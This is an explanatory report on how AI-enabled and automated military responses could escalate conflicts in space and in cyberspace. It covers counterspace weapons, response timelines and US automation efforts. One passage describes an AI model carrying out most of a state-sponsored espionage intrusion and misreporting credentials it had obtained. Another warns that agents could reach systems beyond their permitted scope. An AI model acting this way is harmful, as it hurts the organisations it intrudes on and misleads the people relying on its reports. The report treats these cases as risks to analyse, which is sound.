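# How AI-Enabled Military Responses Could Escalate Differently in Space and in Cyberspace

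## What are escalation and automated response in space and in cyberspace?

Armed forces increasingly use software to detect threats to their satellites and computer networks, and sometimes to respond to them. An automated response is an action that software selects or carries out after detecting a threat, with or without human approval. For example, if a military satellite detects another country's satellite closing in, its onboard software might fire the thrusters to move away before anyone on the ground has looked at the data. On a military network, a security program might detect an intruder using a stolen account and shut the account off within a second.

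Both actions are defensive, and neither would cause much trouble on an ordinary day, but they might during a crisis. The other country could read the sudden burn as a move into position for an attack. Shutting off the account could stall a supply system that troops depend on, and their commanders could blame the enemy for the outage. It is unclear whether responses like these carry different risks of escalation in space and in cyberspace.

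There are some reasons to expect escalation to differ between space and cyberspace. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, treats space as a special case. Attacks there kill few people. Many physical attacks unfold slowly because the distances are long, and orbital mechanics makes it harder to work out who did what. Satellites also follow predictable paths, which favours whoever strikes first. The report discusses cyberspace only briefly, noting its peculiar problems of attribution and retaliation. Comparing the two domains means drawing on largely separate literatures.

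### Escalation and firebreaks

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. This definition follows *Dangerous Thresholds*, an earlier RAND study by Morgan, Mueller and colleagues (2008), and Mazarr and colleagues adopt it. The words "at least one side" matter because two governments can watch the same event with the same information, and only one may conclude that the conflict has changed. Mazarr and colleagues ask whether Chinese leaders in a war over Taiwan would consider American air strikes on the mainland more or less escalatory than attacks on Chinese satellites, and they expect analysts to answer with limited confidence.

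Some escalation is deliberate. In the First World War, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the hope of crippling Britain's war economy. States also escalate to send a message. The United States bombed North Vietnamese industry mainly to persuade Hanoi that continuing the war would be too damaging.

Inadvertent escalation starts when one side deliberately does something that it does not expect the other side to see as crossing a threshold. In *Parameters to Assess Escalation Risks in Space*, Raju (2025) gives the example of a satellite that comes close to a rival's satellite without announcement or explanation. The rival's satellite serves nuclear command and control, so the rival concludes that its nuclear forces are under threat. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, describes a similar case in cyberspace, in which the victim of espionage mistakes it for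 an attack.

Accidental escalation comes from an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised action. For example, a faulty bomb might hit the wrong target, or a soldier might open fire against orders.

Automated responses fit awkwardly into this scheme. If the evading satellite moves as its operators planned and alarms the rival, the escalation is inadvertent. If it moves because a faulty sensor reported an approach that never happened, the escalation is accidental. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Morgan and colleagues recommend learning the enemy's thresholds and stating one's own to guard against inadvertent escalation. They recommend training, clear rules of engagement and firm command to guard against accidents. Nobody can retrain a program during an engagement, so whoever deploys it has to do most of that work beforehand.

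A conflict can also escalate through steps that each look minor. Mazarr and colleagues cite General Douglas MacArthur's advance towards the Chinese border in late 1950, which ended with China entering the Korean War. Software that evaluates each event separately could plausibly add to such escalation without any single response looking excessive.

A firebreak is a boundary between kinds of conflict that the parties recognise and hesitate to cross. The best known separates conventional from nuclear arms. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute, traces it to the view, which became conventional wisdom in the United States and Western Europe, that nuclear weapons exist to prevent wars while conventional ones can still win them. Keeping the two kinds of force physically apart reinforced the boundary. *Surveillance, Situational Awareness, and Warning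 at the Conventional-Strategic Interface*, from CSIS, another Washington institute, argues that this separation has weakened as more delivery systems carry either kind of warhead and as warfare has spread to space and cyberspace. Part of the problem is entanglement, the use of the same system for nuclear and non-nuclear missions, so that an attack on one threatens the other. For example, a satellite might relay messages to both tank brigades and missile submarines.

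Space may have its own firebreak, a recognised boundary between interfering with satellites and destroying them. The *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (Secure World Foundation, 2026), which covers 13 countries, finds that only non-destructive means are in use in active conflicts. This could be because countries recognise such a boundary, or because none has yet seen enough advantage in destroying a satellite.

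### The parts of a space system and the weapons against them

A space system consists of a satellite, stations and receivers on the ground, and the radio links between them. A counterspace weapon is any means of disrupting, damaging or destroying such a system. Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2025) stresses that the satellite is only one possible target.

The bluntest way to attack the satellite itself is to hit it with a direct-ascent weapon, a missile launched from Earth that does not enter orbit first. The collision destroys the target and scatters debris that endangers other countries' satellites, including those of the attacker's allies. China, India, Russia and the United States have all tested such missiles. Raju notes that no state has ever physically struck another state's space system.

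A co-orbital weapon is placed in orbit and can approach or attack another satellite. It might fire a projectile, or grip the target and drag it away. Peaceful satellites use much the same techniques. Swope, Bingen and colleagues (2025) report in *Space Threat Assessment 2025* that in 2022 the Chinese satellite SJ-21 attached itself to a defunct navigation satellite and moved it to a disposal orbit. A craft that can do this could presumably move a working satellite too. Any proximity operation, in which one satellite deliberately moves close to another and stays there, therefore causes unease. Companies are now developing such manoeuvres for refuelling, inspection and debris removal, and Swope and colleagues warn that in a crisis governments could mistake this work for an attack.

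A dazzling laser temporarily blinds an imaging satellite from a distance. It may also damage the sensor when the attacker meant only to interrupt it, which could lead to inadvertent escalation.

Jamming and spoofing attack the radio link. Jamming drowns out the signal with noise, while spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine, causing a ship or drone, for example, to miscalculate its position. Jamming a satellite can disrupt service over a wide area, whereas jamming receivers on the ground affects only those within range. In either case, the interference ends when the transmitter stops, but Raju points out that a state under attack may not know how long the disruption will last and may not assume that it is temporary.

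Ground stations are vulnerable to ordinary bombs and missiles as well as to hacking. Raju thinks states could consider an attack on a station highly escalatory if it breaches their territory.

A satellite's altitude helps determine which weapons can reach it. Low Earth orbit (LEO) extends to about 2,000 km, and a satellite there circles the planet in roughly 90 to 130 minutes. A satellite in geostationary orbit (GEO), about 35,800 km above the equator, matches the Earth's rotation and stays above the same spot, which makes it well suited to communications and missile warning. The Secure World Foundation judges that China's direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles are probably mature against targets in LEO but still experimental against those in higher orbits. Russia's Nudol missile does not appear to threaten satellites beyond LEO. For now, jammers and other satellites are probably a greater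 threat to satellites in GEO than missiles are.

### How a cyber operation unfolds

A cyber operation has three stages: access, preparation and effect. To get access, an attacker might steal a password, exploit an unpatched software flaw, or hide malicious code in a supplier's product. Preparation can take much longer. The intruder maps the network, acquires an administrator's privileges, learns how the target machine works and installs code that waits for an instruction. The human work up to this point may take months, but the code may then take only seconds to wipe a disk, alter data or shut down a control system.

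Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, emphasises how hard it is to gain remote access to nuclear command systems, and observes that states have reason to penetrate them for intelligence in peacetime and for attack in wartime. A defender who finds an intruder before any attack therefore has trouble telling whether the aim is espionage or sabotage, and the intruder's own government may not have decided yet. Swope and colleagues explain that the same foothold can serve espionage, temporary disruption or permanent damage. The purpose of an approaching satellite can be similarly unclear. It may have come to inspect, refuel or destroy another satellite, and these purposes can look alike for much of the approach.

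A cyberattack on a satellite belongs to both domains because it uses an intrusion to target a space system. The largest publicly known attack on a space system, Russia's operation against the Viasat satellite network in February 2022, hit customers' equipment on the ground. According to Secure World Foundation, nearly all disclosed cases have likewise affected users rather than the satellites. When satellite service suddenly fails, the operator may need to search for the cause in orbit and in an office network at the same time. Responses can also cross domains, because a government can answer an intrusion by other means.

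### The five steps of a response

A response has five steps: detect, characterise, attribute, choose and act. All five must fit within the decision window, the time between the first usable warning of a threat and the last moment when a response can still help.

Space domain awareness means detecting, tracking and interpreting objects and activity in orbit. It relies largely on radars and telescopes on the ground, along with sensors on satellites. A satellite's own readings, such as temperature or signal strength, may also provide the first sign of a problem. On a network, software checks login records and traffic for unusual activity.

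Characterisation establishes whether an event was an attack, an accident, a fault or a natural effect. A satellite that stops transmitting may have been hit by a solar storm or had an electrical failure. Secure World Foundation warns that in a tense period, the satellite's government could still assume that a war had begun. On a network, a login at three in the morning could similarly come from an intruder or an engineer working late.

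Attribution means establishing who caused the event. Tracking may identify the owner of a nearby satellite, but it can be harder to find out who jammed a signal or hacked a control system. Hackers often route their traffic through machines in other countries.

The next step is to choose a response. The satellite could move away, close a shutter over its camera or switch to another frequency, and its government could protest or jam a satellite in return. The defenders of a network could quietly watch the intruder, block one account, disconnect a whole base or attack the servers the intrusion came from. Carrying out the response may take a fraction of a second on a network and longer for a satellite that has to change its orbit.

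Many responses do not require both characterisation and attribution. A satellite can dodge an approaching object before anyone knows who owns the object or whether the owner means harm. A security program can block a suspicious account on equally little evidence. Retaliation requires both, and an error in either could direct it at a government that did nothing.

### Who or what makes the decision

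The simplest automation follows a fixed rule that an engineer wrote in advance, such as firing a satellite's thrusters if another object will pass within one kilometre. The program applies the rule every time, including in situations the engineer did not foresee.

*Visionary Versus Reactionary*, a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (Bratu and Azcárate Ortega 2025), defines machine learning as developing algorithms that can identify patterns and make predictions from data. Such a system could learn how a neighbouring satellite normally behaves and flag an unexpected manoeuvre. It estimates what is likely, and it can behave unpredictably. These problems are worse in space because there are few opportunities for training and because the powerful processors that sophisticated AI needs do not yet tolerate radiation well enough to run reliably there.

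A person gives an AI agent a goal, and the agent plans a series of steps, uses other programs as tools and changes the plan as results come in. Unlike a fixed rule, which carries out a choice that a person made long before the event, an agent may arrive at a response that no person had considered.

Automated systems also differ in how much control people keep, whatever type of software they use. With human approval, the software proposes a response and waits for a person to agree. With a human veto, it goes ahead unless a person stops it in time. If nobody answers, perhaps because the enemy has jammed the link to the operator, the software responds only if it doesn't need approval. Some systems may be fully autonomous, allowing neither approval nor veto, so that people decide only when to switch the software on. A veto or full autonomy is appealing in space because a weapon heading for a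 satellite in low Earth orbit may leave only minutes to respond, and Bratu and Azcárate Ortega call the delay of waiting for instructions from the ground potentially disastrous.

Time pressure also makes human approval a weaker safeguard. Mazarr and colleagues review psychological research in which people under time pressure usually gather less information and make worse decisions, and people under stress propose solutions before considering all the options. An officer with forty seconds to accept or reject a machine's recommendation may not have time to do much more than accept it.

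## What do armed forces already automate?

People have given software more control over some steps than others. Software does much of the detection in both space and cyberspace. On computer networks, it also acts many times a day without human approval. In orbit, the only actions it is known to take on its own are avoiding collisions and handling routine satellite upkeep, although several companies and some retired officers want to automate much more.

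Press releases are a poor guide to how much armed forces have automated. The Center for Space Policy and Strategy (2025), a research group within the American non-profit Aerospace Corporation, complains that people mistake ordinary automation in space for AI, and that companies market products on their AI capabilities without clear definitions. A program's label matters less than whether operators rely on it every day, have only tried it, or have only read a proposal for it.

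### Detecting and characterising a threat

US Space Command, which directs American military operations in space, already uses an AI platform called the Maven Smart System in its operations centre. Its commander, General Stephen Whiting, said Maven helps to manage the "adversary space order of battle", according to Defense Daily's *USSPACECOM Chief Tout's Maven's Role In Space Domain Awareness*. The term roughly means a running inventory of the other side's space forces. Keeping such an inventory is a more limited task than judging what those forces are about to do.

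Much of the underlying work is more mundane, such as picking faint moving dots out of telescope images and deciding where each telescope should look next. *AI on the Edge of Space* (Huynh, 2025), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviews neural networks that could speed up both tasks. It also covers LIME, which estimates which parts of an input most influenced a program's answer. An operator could use LIME to check whether a network had reacted to a satellite or to a smudge of stray light. The paper recommends that the Space Force adopt some of the more mature tracking models immediately, so presumably some were ready in mid-2025 but not yet in service.

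Telling whether a satellite is behaving oddly is harder than finding it. A satellite in GEO makes small burns at fairly regular intervals to hold its position. A program can learn this pattern from years of tracking data and raise an alert when the satellite departs from it, though an unusual movement is not necessarily hostile. Thomas Roberts of MIT described such a model in *To kill the kill chains*, a Breaking Defense article from about early 2024.

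Operators did not entirely trust these programs. At a summit on space and AI that Breaking Defense covered, Lieutenant Colonel Ashton Harvey of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, said that people usually dismiss a surprising result as a machine error, when in many cases it was something nobody had imagined. Pat Biltgen of the consultancy Booz Allen said that one glaring mistake can make operators reluctant to use a program that is nearly always right. Either reaction could lead an officer to ignore a real warning. Neither man mentioned the risk of trusting the programs too much.

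Since then the Space Force has put a lot of effort into judging intentions. Its TAP Lab in Colorado Springs publishes lists of problems and invites companies to work on them in three-month programmes. *Space Force opens secretive space tracking to commercial firms* (Erwin, 2026) reports that more than 400 companies took part in two years. One focus is distinguishing a normal manoeuvre from a hostile one. The lab's chief, Major Sean Allen, said this would let him make predictions about intent ten or a hundred times faster, but the article gives no error rate. Faster predictions could give commanders more time to check them, if commanders use the time for that.

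Many of these tools are still being brought into service. The lab now belongs to Kronos, the Space Force's programme for modern battle management software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Wants to Get Battle Management Tools from Lab to Operations Faster* reports that in February 2026 the programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Collin Greiser, set out to move more of the lab's tools into Kronos over the next 18 months. Welder's Arc, a threat-warning system from the lab, was still a prototype when Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm, described it.

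Automatic detection has long been routine on computer networks. Some programs compare files and traffic with the traces of earlier attacks. Others learn what is normal for each user and machine and flag departures, much as Roberts's model does for satellites. They can often characterise an event too, at least by recognising familiar malware. Human analysts still make most judgements about whether an intruder came to spy or to sabotage.

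The computers on satellites have lagged behind. In Kratos' *AI-Powered On-Orbit Intrusion Detection Becomes a New Line of Defense*, Dick Wilkinson of Proof Labs, which develops cybersecurity platforms for satellite networks, says that spacecraft have lacked security for practically their whole history and that this is now changing. He has a commercial interest in the claim, but Secure World Foundation also reports that some communications satellites in GEO do not encrypt their data.

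### Attributing it

Attribution has proved harder to automate. Software can identify a satellite's owner by matching an observation to a catalogue of tracked objects, though a satellite that manoeuvres just before or after a scheduled observation can throw off the match. There is no such catalogue of hackers, so analysts compare an intruder's code, servers and habits with those in earlier cases, and governments then have to agree on what to say. The United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia for the Viasat operation on 10 May 2022, nearly eleven weeks after it happened, though their intelligence agencies may well have known much sooner. No government appears to have said that it lets software settle attribution alone, and a response that takes seconds will usually have to be made without attribution.

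### Choosing a response

Kronos will also include Mosaic, a program from the American company True Anomaly. The Space Force selected it to help operators match their resources to a mission's requirements, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Space Force adds commercial software capability to Kronos battle management effort*. Allen foresees tools that spot threatening behaviour and then recommend courses of action, which would still leave the choice to a person.

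The rules for using such tools were unfinished at the end of 2025. ExecutiveGov reports that more than 70 leaders from US Space Command and its components met that winter to apply AI to operational planning, and that one of their goals was to develop a governance model for using it responsibly.

Armagno and Crider (2026), both retired Space Force generals, argue in *Agentic AI* that the service should build agents that can draw up options and also carry them out at machine speed. So far, its training command has tested TALOS, an AI agent from the company Slingshot that plays an unpredictable opponent in exercises on orbital manoeuvres, according to SpaceWar.

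Network defenders often choose their responses in advance. An analyst writes a playbook, a set of instructions such as "if an account logs in from two continents within an hour, suspend it", and the software follows it when the event occurs. Choosing a response and carrying it out are then effectively one step.

### Acting in orbit

Automatic collision avoidance is the clearest case of software moving satellites every day. A program predicts the paths of two objects, estimates the probability that they will collide and plans a small burn if that probability exceeds a set threshold. *Space Force Is Testing AI to Automate Ops—and Eyeing More*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that SpaceX has made thousands of automated manoeuvres to protect its Starlink satellites. Starlink is a commercial constellation that armed forces also use. Other operators have sometimes disputed how its satellites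 behave. The same article describes R2C2, a Space Force system for controlling satellites that must move often, to dodge threats or meet another craft for refuelling. The Space Force had begun using R2C2 to contact experimental satellites and hoped to extend it to all the satellites of Delta 9, its orbital warfare unit.

In August 2026 Shield AI, an American defence company, ran a more ambitious program, Hivemind, in orbit for the first time, on a commercial satellite in LEO. Hivemind had previously flown drones and fighter jets. SatNews (2026) reports that the satellite carried out 189 of Hivemind's commands over consecutive 24-hour tests, after a second program from the company Sedaro had checked them. The commands were for taking images, diagnosing faults, managing the battery and pointing the satellite. According to Shield AI (2026), operators at NOVI Space, which owns the satellite,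 helped with verification. Neither account mentions a change of orbit or an approach to another object. According to Payload, the companies eventually aim for satellites that work through possible manoeuvres and carry them out for themselves.

For now, agents that handle proximity operations exist mostly in research papers and plans. CSET's paper draws on recent technical papers and defence policy documents to examine how an onboard agent might manage an encounter with a hostile satellite. It urges the Space Force to define the limits of autonomy in orbit and set up rigorous testing. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Adaptive and Intelligent Space (AIS)* (2025), a research call for the Space Force, calls for studies of whether onboard threat prediction and autonomous decision-making are feasible, before any commitment to a demonstration.

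A European demonstration may come first. EnduroSat and Shield Space plan a mission in 2027 in which an autonomous chaser spacecraft will conduct close proximity operations (Erwin, 2026). *Drone warfare in space* (Piesing, 2026) describes a proposal by Shield Space, a British start-up, for swarms of up to 100 small satellites that would use lasers to defend larger ones, at a cost of less than £100 million. These are commercial ventures, and no European armed force is known to have bought such a swarm. Secure World Foundation notes that France and Germany have shown interest in lasers that could disable satellites without destroying them, but this interest does not indicate whether a person or a machine would fire them.

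China is building AI into its satellites so that they can process data on board and decide what to observe, according to *Space Race in the 21st Century* (2023) by SCSP, an American think tank. Chinese satellites have also practised close manoeuvres in low Earth orbit, which an American general likened to "dogfighting" in March 2025 (Liang, *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons*, 2026). It is unclear whether the satellites flew any of these manoeuvres without help from the ground. Even less is public about the software behind Russia's counterspace weapons, although the weapons themselves are fairly well documented.

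### What a satellite's computer can manage

An onboard agent has very little power to work with because it shares the satellite's electricity with the radio and the sensors. Its processor can also shed heat only by radiating it, since the satellite is in a vacuum. Kratos' *AI-Enabled Autonomous Mission Operations* lists a Belgian computer that performs up to 157 trillion operations per second. A single data-centre chip can perform more than ten times as many. A satellite could therefore run a small program that recognises ships or clouds, but probably not one of the largest language models.

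Wang (2026), in *On-Orbit Space AI*, explains that a radiation particle can flip a bit in a satellite's memory, which may crash the computer or silently corrupt its data. Silent corruption is harder to notice than a crash because the program keeps running and may produce a wrong answer. For example, the satellite might falsely detect an approaching object and move to avoid it. Wang recommends redundancy, checks on the plausibility of results, and a cautious fallback mode. These protections use some of the satellite's already scarce computing power.

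Many satellites can also reach a ground station or a neighbouring satellite only at certain times. This makes autonomy attractive, but it also means that satellites in a group may be working from different or outdated information. Wang rates AI on the ground as very mature, AI on a single satellite as mature, and constellations of cooperating agents as only moderately mature and very hard to verify.

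Wang's rating for single satellites is more optimistic than the view of Bratu and Azcárate Ortega, who doubted that powerful processors could yet run reliably in orbit. The two assessments may be compatible, because discarding cloudy pictures needs less computing than fighting another satellite, and a mistake does less harm. Endurance is also a concern. *Onboard AI at the Orbital Edge*, a 2026 debrief of an experiment from the US military's Space Test Program, names radiation and heat over a four-year mission as the main challenges.

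### The American weapons in orbit

On 14 September 2026, the Secretary of the Air Force, Troy Meink, said that the United States has "on-orbit space control weapons" that can defend its forces. No American official had acknowledged such weapons before. *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons* (Albon, 2026) reports that Meink called the phrasing "very well thought out". China responded by warning against turning space into a "battlefield", according to CBS News' *U.S. confirms for the first time that it has deployed weapons* (2026).

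The next day General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, said the weapons can defend American forces against "space-enabled attacks". Liang takes this to mean that the Pentagon might also use them against satellites that help an enemy fight on Earth, for example by locating targets.

Officials have said almost nothing else. According to West (2026), in *U.S. Weapons in Orbit*, they have not disclosed what the weapons are, how many there are, where they are, what effects they have, whether anyone has tested them, or when and how the United States would use them. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation has suggested that a jammer is one plausible possibility, because American officials worry so much about debris, which jamming does not create. Officials also have not said whether AI has any role in the weapons. U.S. Space Force's *SecAF announces on-orbit space control weapons*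 (2026) opens with Meink's call to defeat "AI-enabled threats", but that phrase refers to what adversaries might do. It is therefore unknown whether a person would approve each use of the American weapons.

*Ensuring American Space Superiority* (Federal Register, 2025), the executive order that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, does not settle the matter either. It makes it a priority to "detect, characterize, and counter threats" from very low orbits out to the region around the Moon, a list that does not include attribution. The order gave the national security adviser 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to implement a space security strategy. It calls for prototype missile defences by 2028, as part of an effort that includes interceptors in space. It mentions neither AI nor autonomy. Albon writes that the order underlines the Space Force's part in "the attack mission", but the order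 never names the Space Force, and "counter" is about as close as it comes to mentioning attack.

### Acting on one's own network and on someone else's

Armed forces let software act inside their own networks on a scale that has no equivalent in orbit. Security programs quarantine files, drop suspicious traffic and disconnect infected machines. The US Defense Department's Comply-to-Connect programme checks devices that try to join its networks and can isolate those that fail. The department's *Zero Trust Strategy* (2022), a plan for networks that trust no user or device by default, makes automation one of its seven pillars. A mistaken block can do real damage, but it usually affects the defender first, and the defender can often reverse it.

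Acting in another country's network is different because that country's government may see it as an attack. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor, told the journalist James Bamford about MonsterMind, a program that would block foreign attacks automatically and could also strike back with no human involvement. He objected that it might hit an innocent country through which the attackers had routed their traffic. His account of the automatic retaliation remains unconfirmed. Two years later DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged a contest in which seven computers attacked one another's software and patched their own without human help. The contest ran on an isolated network, so the attacks could not provoke anyone outside it.

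Spies have since used AI against real targets. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), by the American AI company Anthropic, describes how what Anthropic identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group used its model Claude against about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work. The campaign shows that software can carry out most of an intrusion, but this was planned espionage, and an automated response would have to work in whatever time the victim had.

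Models have improved a good deal since then. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. None of this was a test of automated retaliation. To retaliate, an agent would still need to identify whom to strike, and would often need access to an unfamiliar network.

Such an agent might also reach other people's systems without anyone intending it. A policy can easily restrict an agent to its operator's network, but the restriction is harder to enforce when the agent has an internet connection. If a military agent entered someone else's system during a crisis, the victim might complain before the agent's commanders knew about it.

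The table sets out the public evidence for each step.

| Step | Space | Cyberspace |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | In use, with newer tracking models still arriving | In use everywhere |
| Characterise | Tools to flag odd manoeuvres and predict intent in development | In use for known malware; analysts judge purpose |
| Attribute | Software matches objects to a catalogue; jamming and hacking need analysts | Mostly analysts |
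| Choose | Planning aids on order; agents that decide only proposed | In use, through playbooks written beforehand |
| Act on one's own systems | In use for commercial collision avoidance; imaging, power and pointing tested; autonomous close approaches planned | In use: blocking and isolating |
| Act against an opponent | US weapons in orbit; any role for AI undisclosed | Espionage largely run by AI; automatic retaliation unconfirmed |

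## How much time is there to respond?

Some attacks in space and in cyberspace happen too fast for people to respond, but many others take hours, days or months. The usual argument for automating responses is that people are too slow. CSET expects AI on satellites to speed up decisions and help more satellites survive, and Armagno and Crider want agents that act at machine speed. That phrase is older than today's AI. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected algorithms to push the pace of armed conflict to "machine speed".

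### The condition for human control

A person can control a response only if:

time to detect + time to characterise + time to decide + time to send the command < decision window

Detection here means turning the first sensor reading into an alert. The time to respond runs out before the attack takes effect, because the response itself needs time to work. If a satellite has to coast for five minutes after a burn to get clear, a command that arrives four minutes before impact is too late. A government that wants to retaliate also needs time to attribute the attack.

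Software can shorten the total response time without making the decision itself. If a program cuts characterisation from twenty minutes to one, the officer on duty has nineteen more minutes to think. A faster link to the satellite also helps. Removing the person from the decision is therefore only one of several ways an armed force can respond faster.

### Missiles, lasers and jammers

A missile attack on a satellite in LEO is the strongest case for Bratu and Azcárate Ortega's warning about waiting for orders. Reesman and Wilson (2020) estimate in *The Physics of Space War* that a direct-ascent missile can reach LEO in under ten minutes.

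Suppose a missile will hit a satellite eight minutes after launch, and a warning satellite reports the launch after one minute. A burn that changes the target satellite's speed by 1 metre per second moves it about 240 metres off its predicted path in four minutes, but only 60 metres in one. To get the full 240 metres, the burn has to happen by minute four, so the operators have three minutes to work out which satellite is in danger, approve the burn and transmit the command. The satellite may still be hit, because the interceptor steers itself over the last stretch, although it carries little fuel for this.

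A well-drilled crew with a command already prepared might manage that in three minutes. Reaching the satellite could be harder. A ground station can contact a satellite at 550 km for roughly ten minutes at most as it passes overhead, and the next pass may be an hour and a half or much longer away. If the missile is launched between passes, even an instant decision on the ground won't help. The operators could build more stations or relay commands through other satellites, which would cost money but keep a person in charge. They could also let the satellite respond without waiting for a command.

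An onboard agent that decides to dodge within a millisecond also cannot save a satellite that manoeuvres too slowly. Many satellites have electric thrusters, which use little propellant but push so weakly that changing velocity by 1 metre per second can take an hour or more.

An attack on a satellite in GEO takes much longer. Reesman and Wilson put the flight time at under five hours, and the satellite stays in view of the same ground stations all day. A burn of 1 metre per second an hour before impact would move it about 3.6 km. If someone notices the launch promptly, officers have time to compare tracks from several sensors and call a minister.

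Nobody has destroyed a satellite in GEO. The closest thing to a test of such an attack was a Chinese launch in 2013 that peaked at 30,000 km. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* treats that launch as a sign that China may already have a basic ability to reach higher orbits. Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) cites an analysis by Wang Ting, who found no support for the claim that the launch carried a scientific payload. He concluded that the most likely targets for an anti-satellite weapon of this kind were the American early-warning satellites over Asia. An attack on those satellites would be extremely alarming because they are used to detect nuclear missiles, but it could still leave hours for a decision.

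Lasers and jammers give no warning. Their beams take about 0.002 seconds to reach a satellite at 550 km and about 0.12 seconds to reach one in GEO, and they are already having an effect when the satellite senses them. The time to respond therefore depends on how quickly the harm builds up. If a jammer cuts a link that troops can do without for ten minutes, the operators have ten minutes to switch frequency. A laser strong enough to damage a sensor may allow no time, so the satellite has to close its shutter without waiting for operators, which threatens nobody.

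Such attacks can still need preparation. Reesman and Wilson explain that a jammer has to match its target's frequency, polarisation and signal strength. Satellites follow predictable paths, so an attacker can study the signal beforehand. Once ready, the attacker can attack repeatedly and switch between targets. Reesman and Wilson compare jammers, lasers and cyberattacks to a machine gun, and weapons that must physically hit a satellite to a sniper's rifle.

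### How long one satellite takes to reach another

Satellites travel at several kilometres per second, but moving one close to another usually takes a long time. An article in War on the Rocks argues that speed "is not actually the biggest driver of fighting in space", because orbits are predictable and both sides can plan an encounter well in advance.

An attacker normally begins by matching the target's orbital plane, the flat surface that contains its path around the Earth. Changing planes in orbit takes a lot of fuel. Reesman and Wilson mention a GEO satellite that a rocket left in a plane tilted 17 degrees too far, and correcting the error used about 40 per cent of the fuel meant to last the satellite's whole life. They expect an attacker in LEO to launch straight into the target's plane and then approach gradually over many days.

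To catch up with a satellite ahead of it in the same orbit, the attacker drops slightly lower. By Kepler's third law, the time an orbit takes grows with its radius *r* to the power of 3/2. Lowering a satellite by a small distance *d* therefore shortens each circuit by a fraction 3*d*/2*r*. A full circuit is 2π*r* long, so in each orbit the lower satellite gains:

2π*r* × 3*d*/2*r* = 3π*d*

*The Delicate Dance of Orbital Rendezvous* (2019) gives the same result. The radius cancels out, so the gain per orbit is the same at any altitude. With *d* = 10 km, the lower satellite gains about 94 km per orbit and closes a gap of 200 km in about 2.1 orbits. That takes about 3.4 hours at an altitude of 550 km, where an orbit takes 96 minutes, and about two days in GEO, where an orbit takes a day.

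In May 2026, four Russian military satellites made such an approach, matching the orbital plane of ICEYE-X36, a Finnish company's radar satellite that supplies images to Ukraine's armed forces. The analytics firm Integrity ISR described the manoeuvres on 22 May, according to Meduza's *Four Russian military satellites came within 13 kilometers of a radar satellite*.

*Analysis of the Cosmos 2612* (2026) follows one of the four through public tracking data. In mid-April its orbital plane was about 3 degrees from that of its target, ICEYE-X36. The Earth's equatorial bulge slowly turns orbits, and this cut the difference to 0.9 degrees by mid-May without any manoeuvre. A burn then reduced it to 0.05 degrees. Between 30 September and 12 October, Cosmos 2612 drifted relative to ICEYE-X36 at about 79 metres per second, close to the 78 that the drift formula predicts. It stopped about 454 km behind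 the target, then dropped by about 2.4 km to catch up. At that difference in altitude it would gain about 23 km per orbit and close the gap in roughly 32 hours. By the closest approach, the two orbits differed in size by 2 metres.

Nearly five months passed between the plane change and the final approach, which gave people plenty of time to decide what to do. But the approach could have come much sooner. In *Checkmate?*, Juliana Suess, an analyst at the London defence institute RUSI, wrote that once the planes matched, the Russian satellites could close in with relatively little warning.

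A powered approach can be much faster than a drift. At an altitude of 550 km, a satellite 200 km from its target could arrive in a little over half an hour if it burned enough fuel to change its speed by about 100 metres per second. Stopping there would take more fuel, but an attacker that means to collide doesn't need to stop. But according to Reesman and Wilson, a satellite at 500 km needs at least four hours to catch a target on the far side of the Earth by climbing, and about eighteen by descending, because too large a braking burn would drop it into the atmosphere. In GEO, the equivalent chase can take several days, even with large burns that other operators would probably notice.

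Some attackers can skip matching planes and instead wait to collide with the target at very high speed where their orbits cross. Reesman and Wilson point out that this could look like a harmless crossing until impact. Patchy tracking also cuts the time available. If a radar first detects the attacker two hours after its burn, a drift of 3.4 hours leaves only 1.4 hours to respond.

Countries could also have less time to respond if armed satellites routinely operate close to other satellites. Secure World Foundation reports that more countries want "bodyguard" satellites, which would stay near valuable spacecraft to protect them. If a bodyguard attacked a rival's satellite nearby, the rival would have little warning.

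### Months of preparation and seconds of damage

Cyberattacks can also take a long time to prepare and very little time to do damage, and the difference can be even greater. In April 2017, attackers put a back door into Ukrainian accounting software. In June, they used it to spread the NotPetya malware, which the United States and Britain blamed on the Russian military. NotPetya brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in about 45 seconds, according to the journalist Andy Greenberg. Defenders had more than two months to find the back door, but nobody could have stopped the damage by hand in 45 seconds.

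Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, describes cyber conflict as fast in its individual actions but slower in its operations and strategy. He doubts AI will make the fast actions much faster, because files already download about as quickly as the network allows, large neural networks are slower than ordinary software, and attackers sometimes have to hold back to avoid detection. He expects AI to save more time on slow technical work, such as finding software flaws, working out how a program operates, or writing patches. The hacking ability of models like Claude Mythos Preview suggests he was right about finding flaws. If attackers can prepare in days instead of months, defenders will lose much of the time they now have to catch an intruder.

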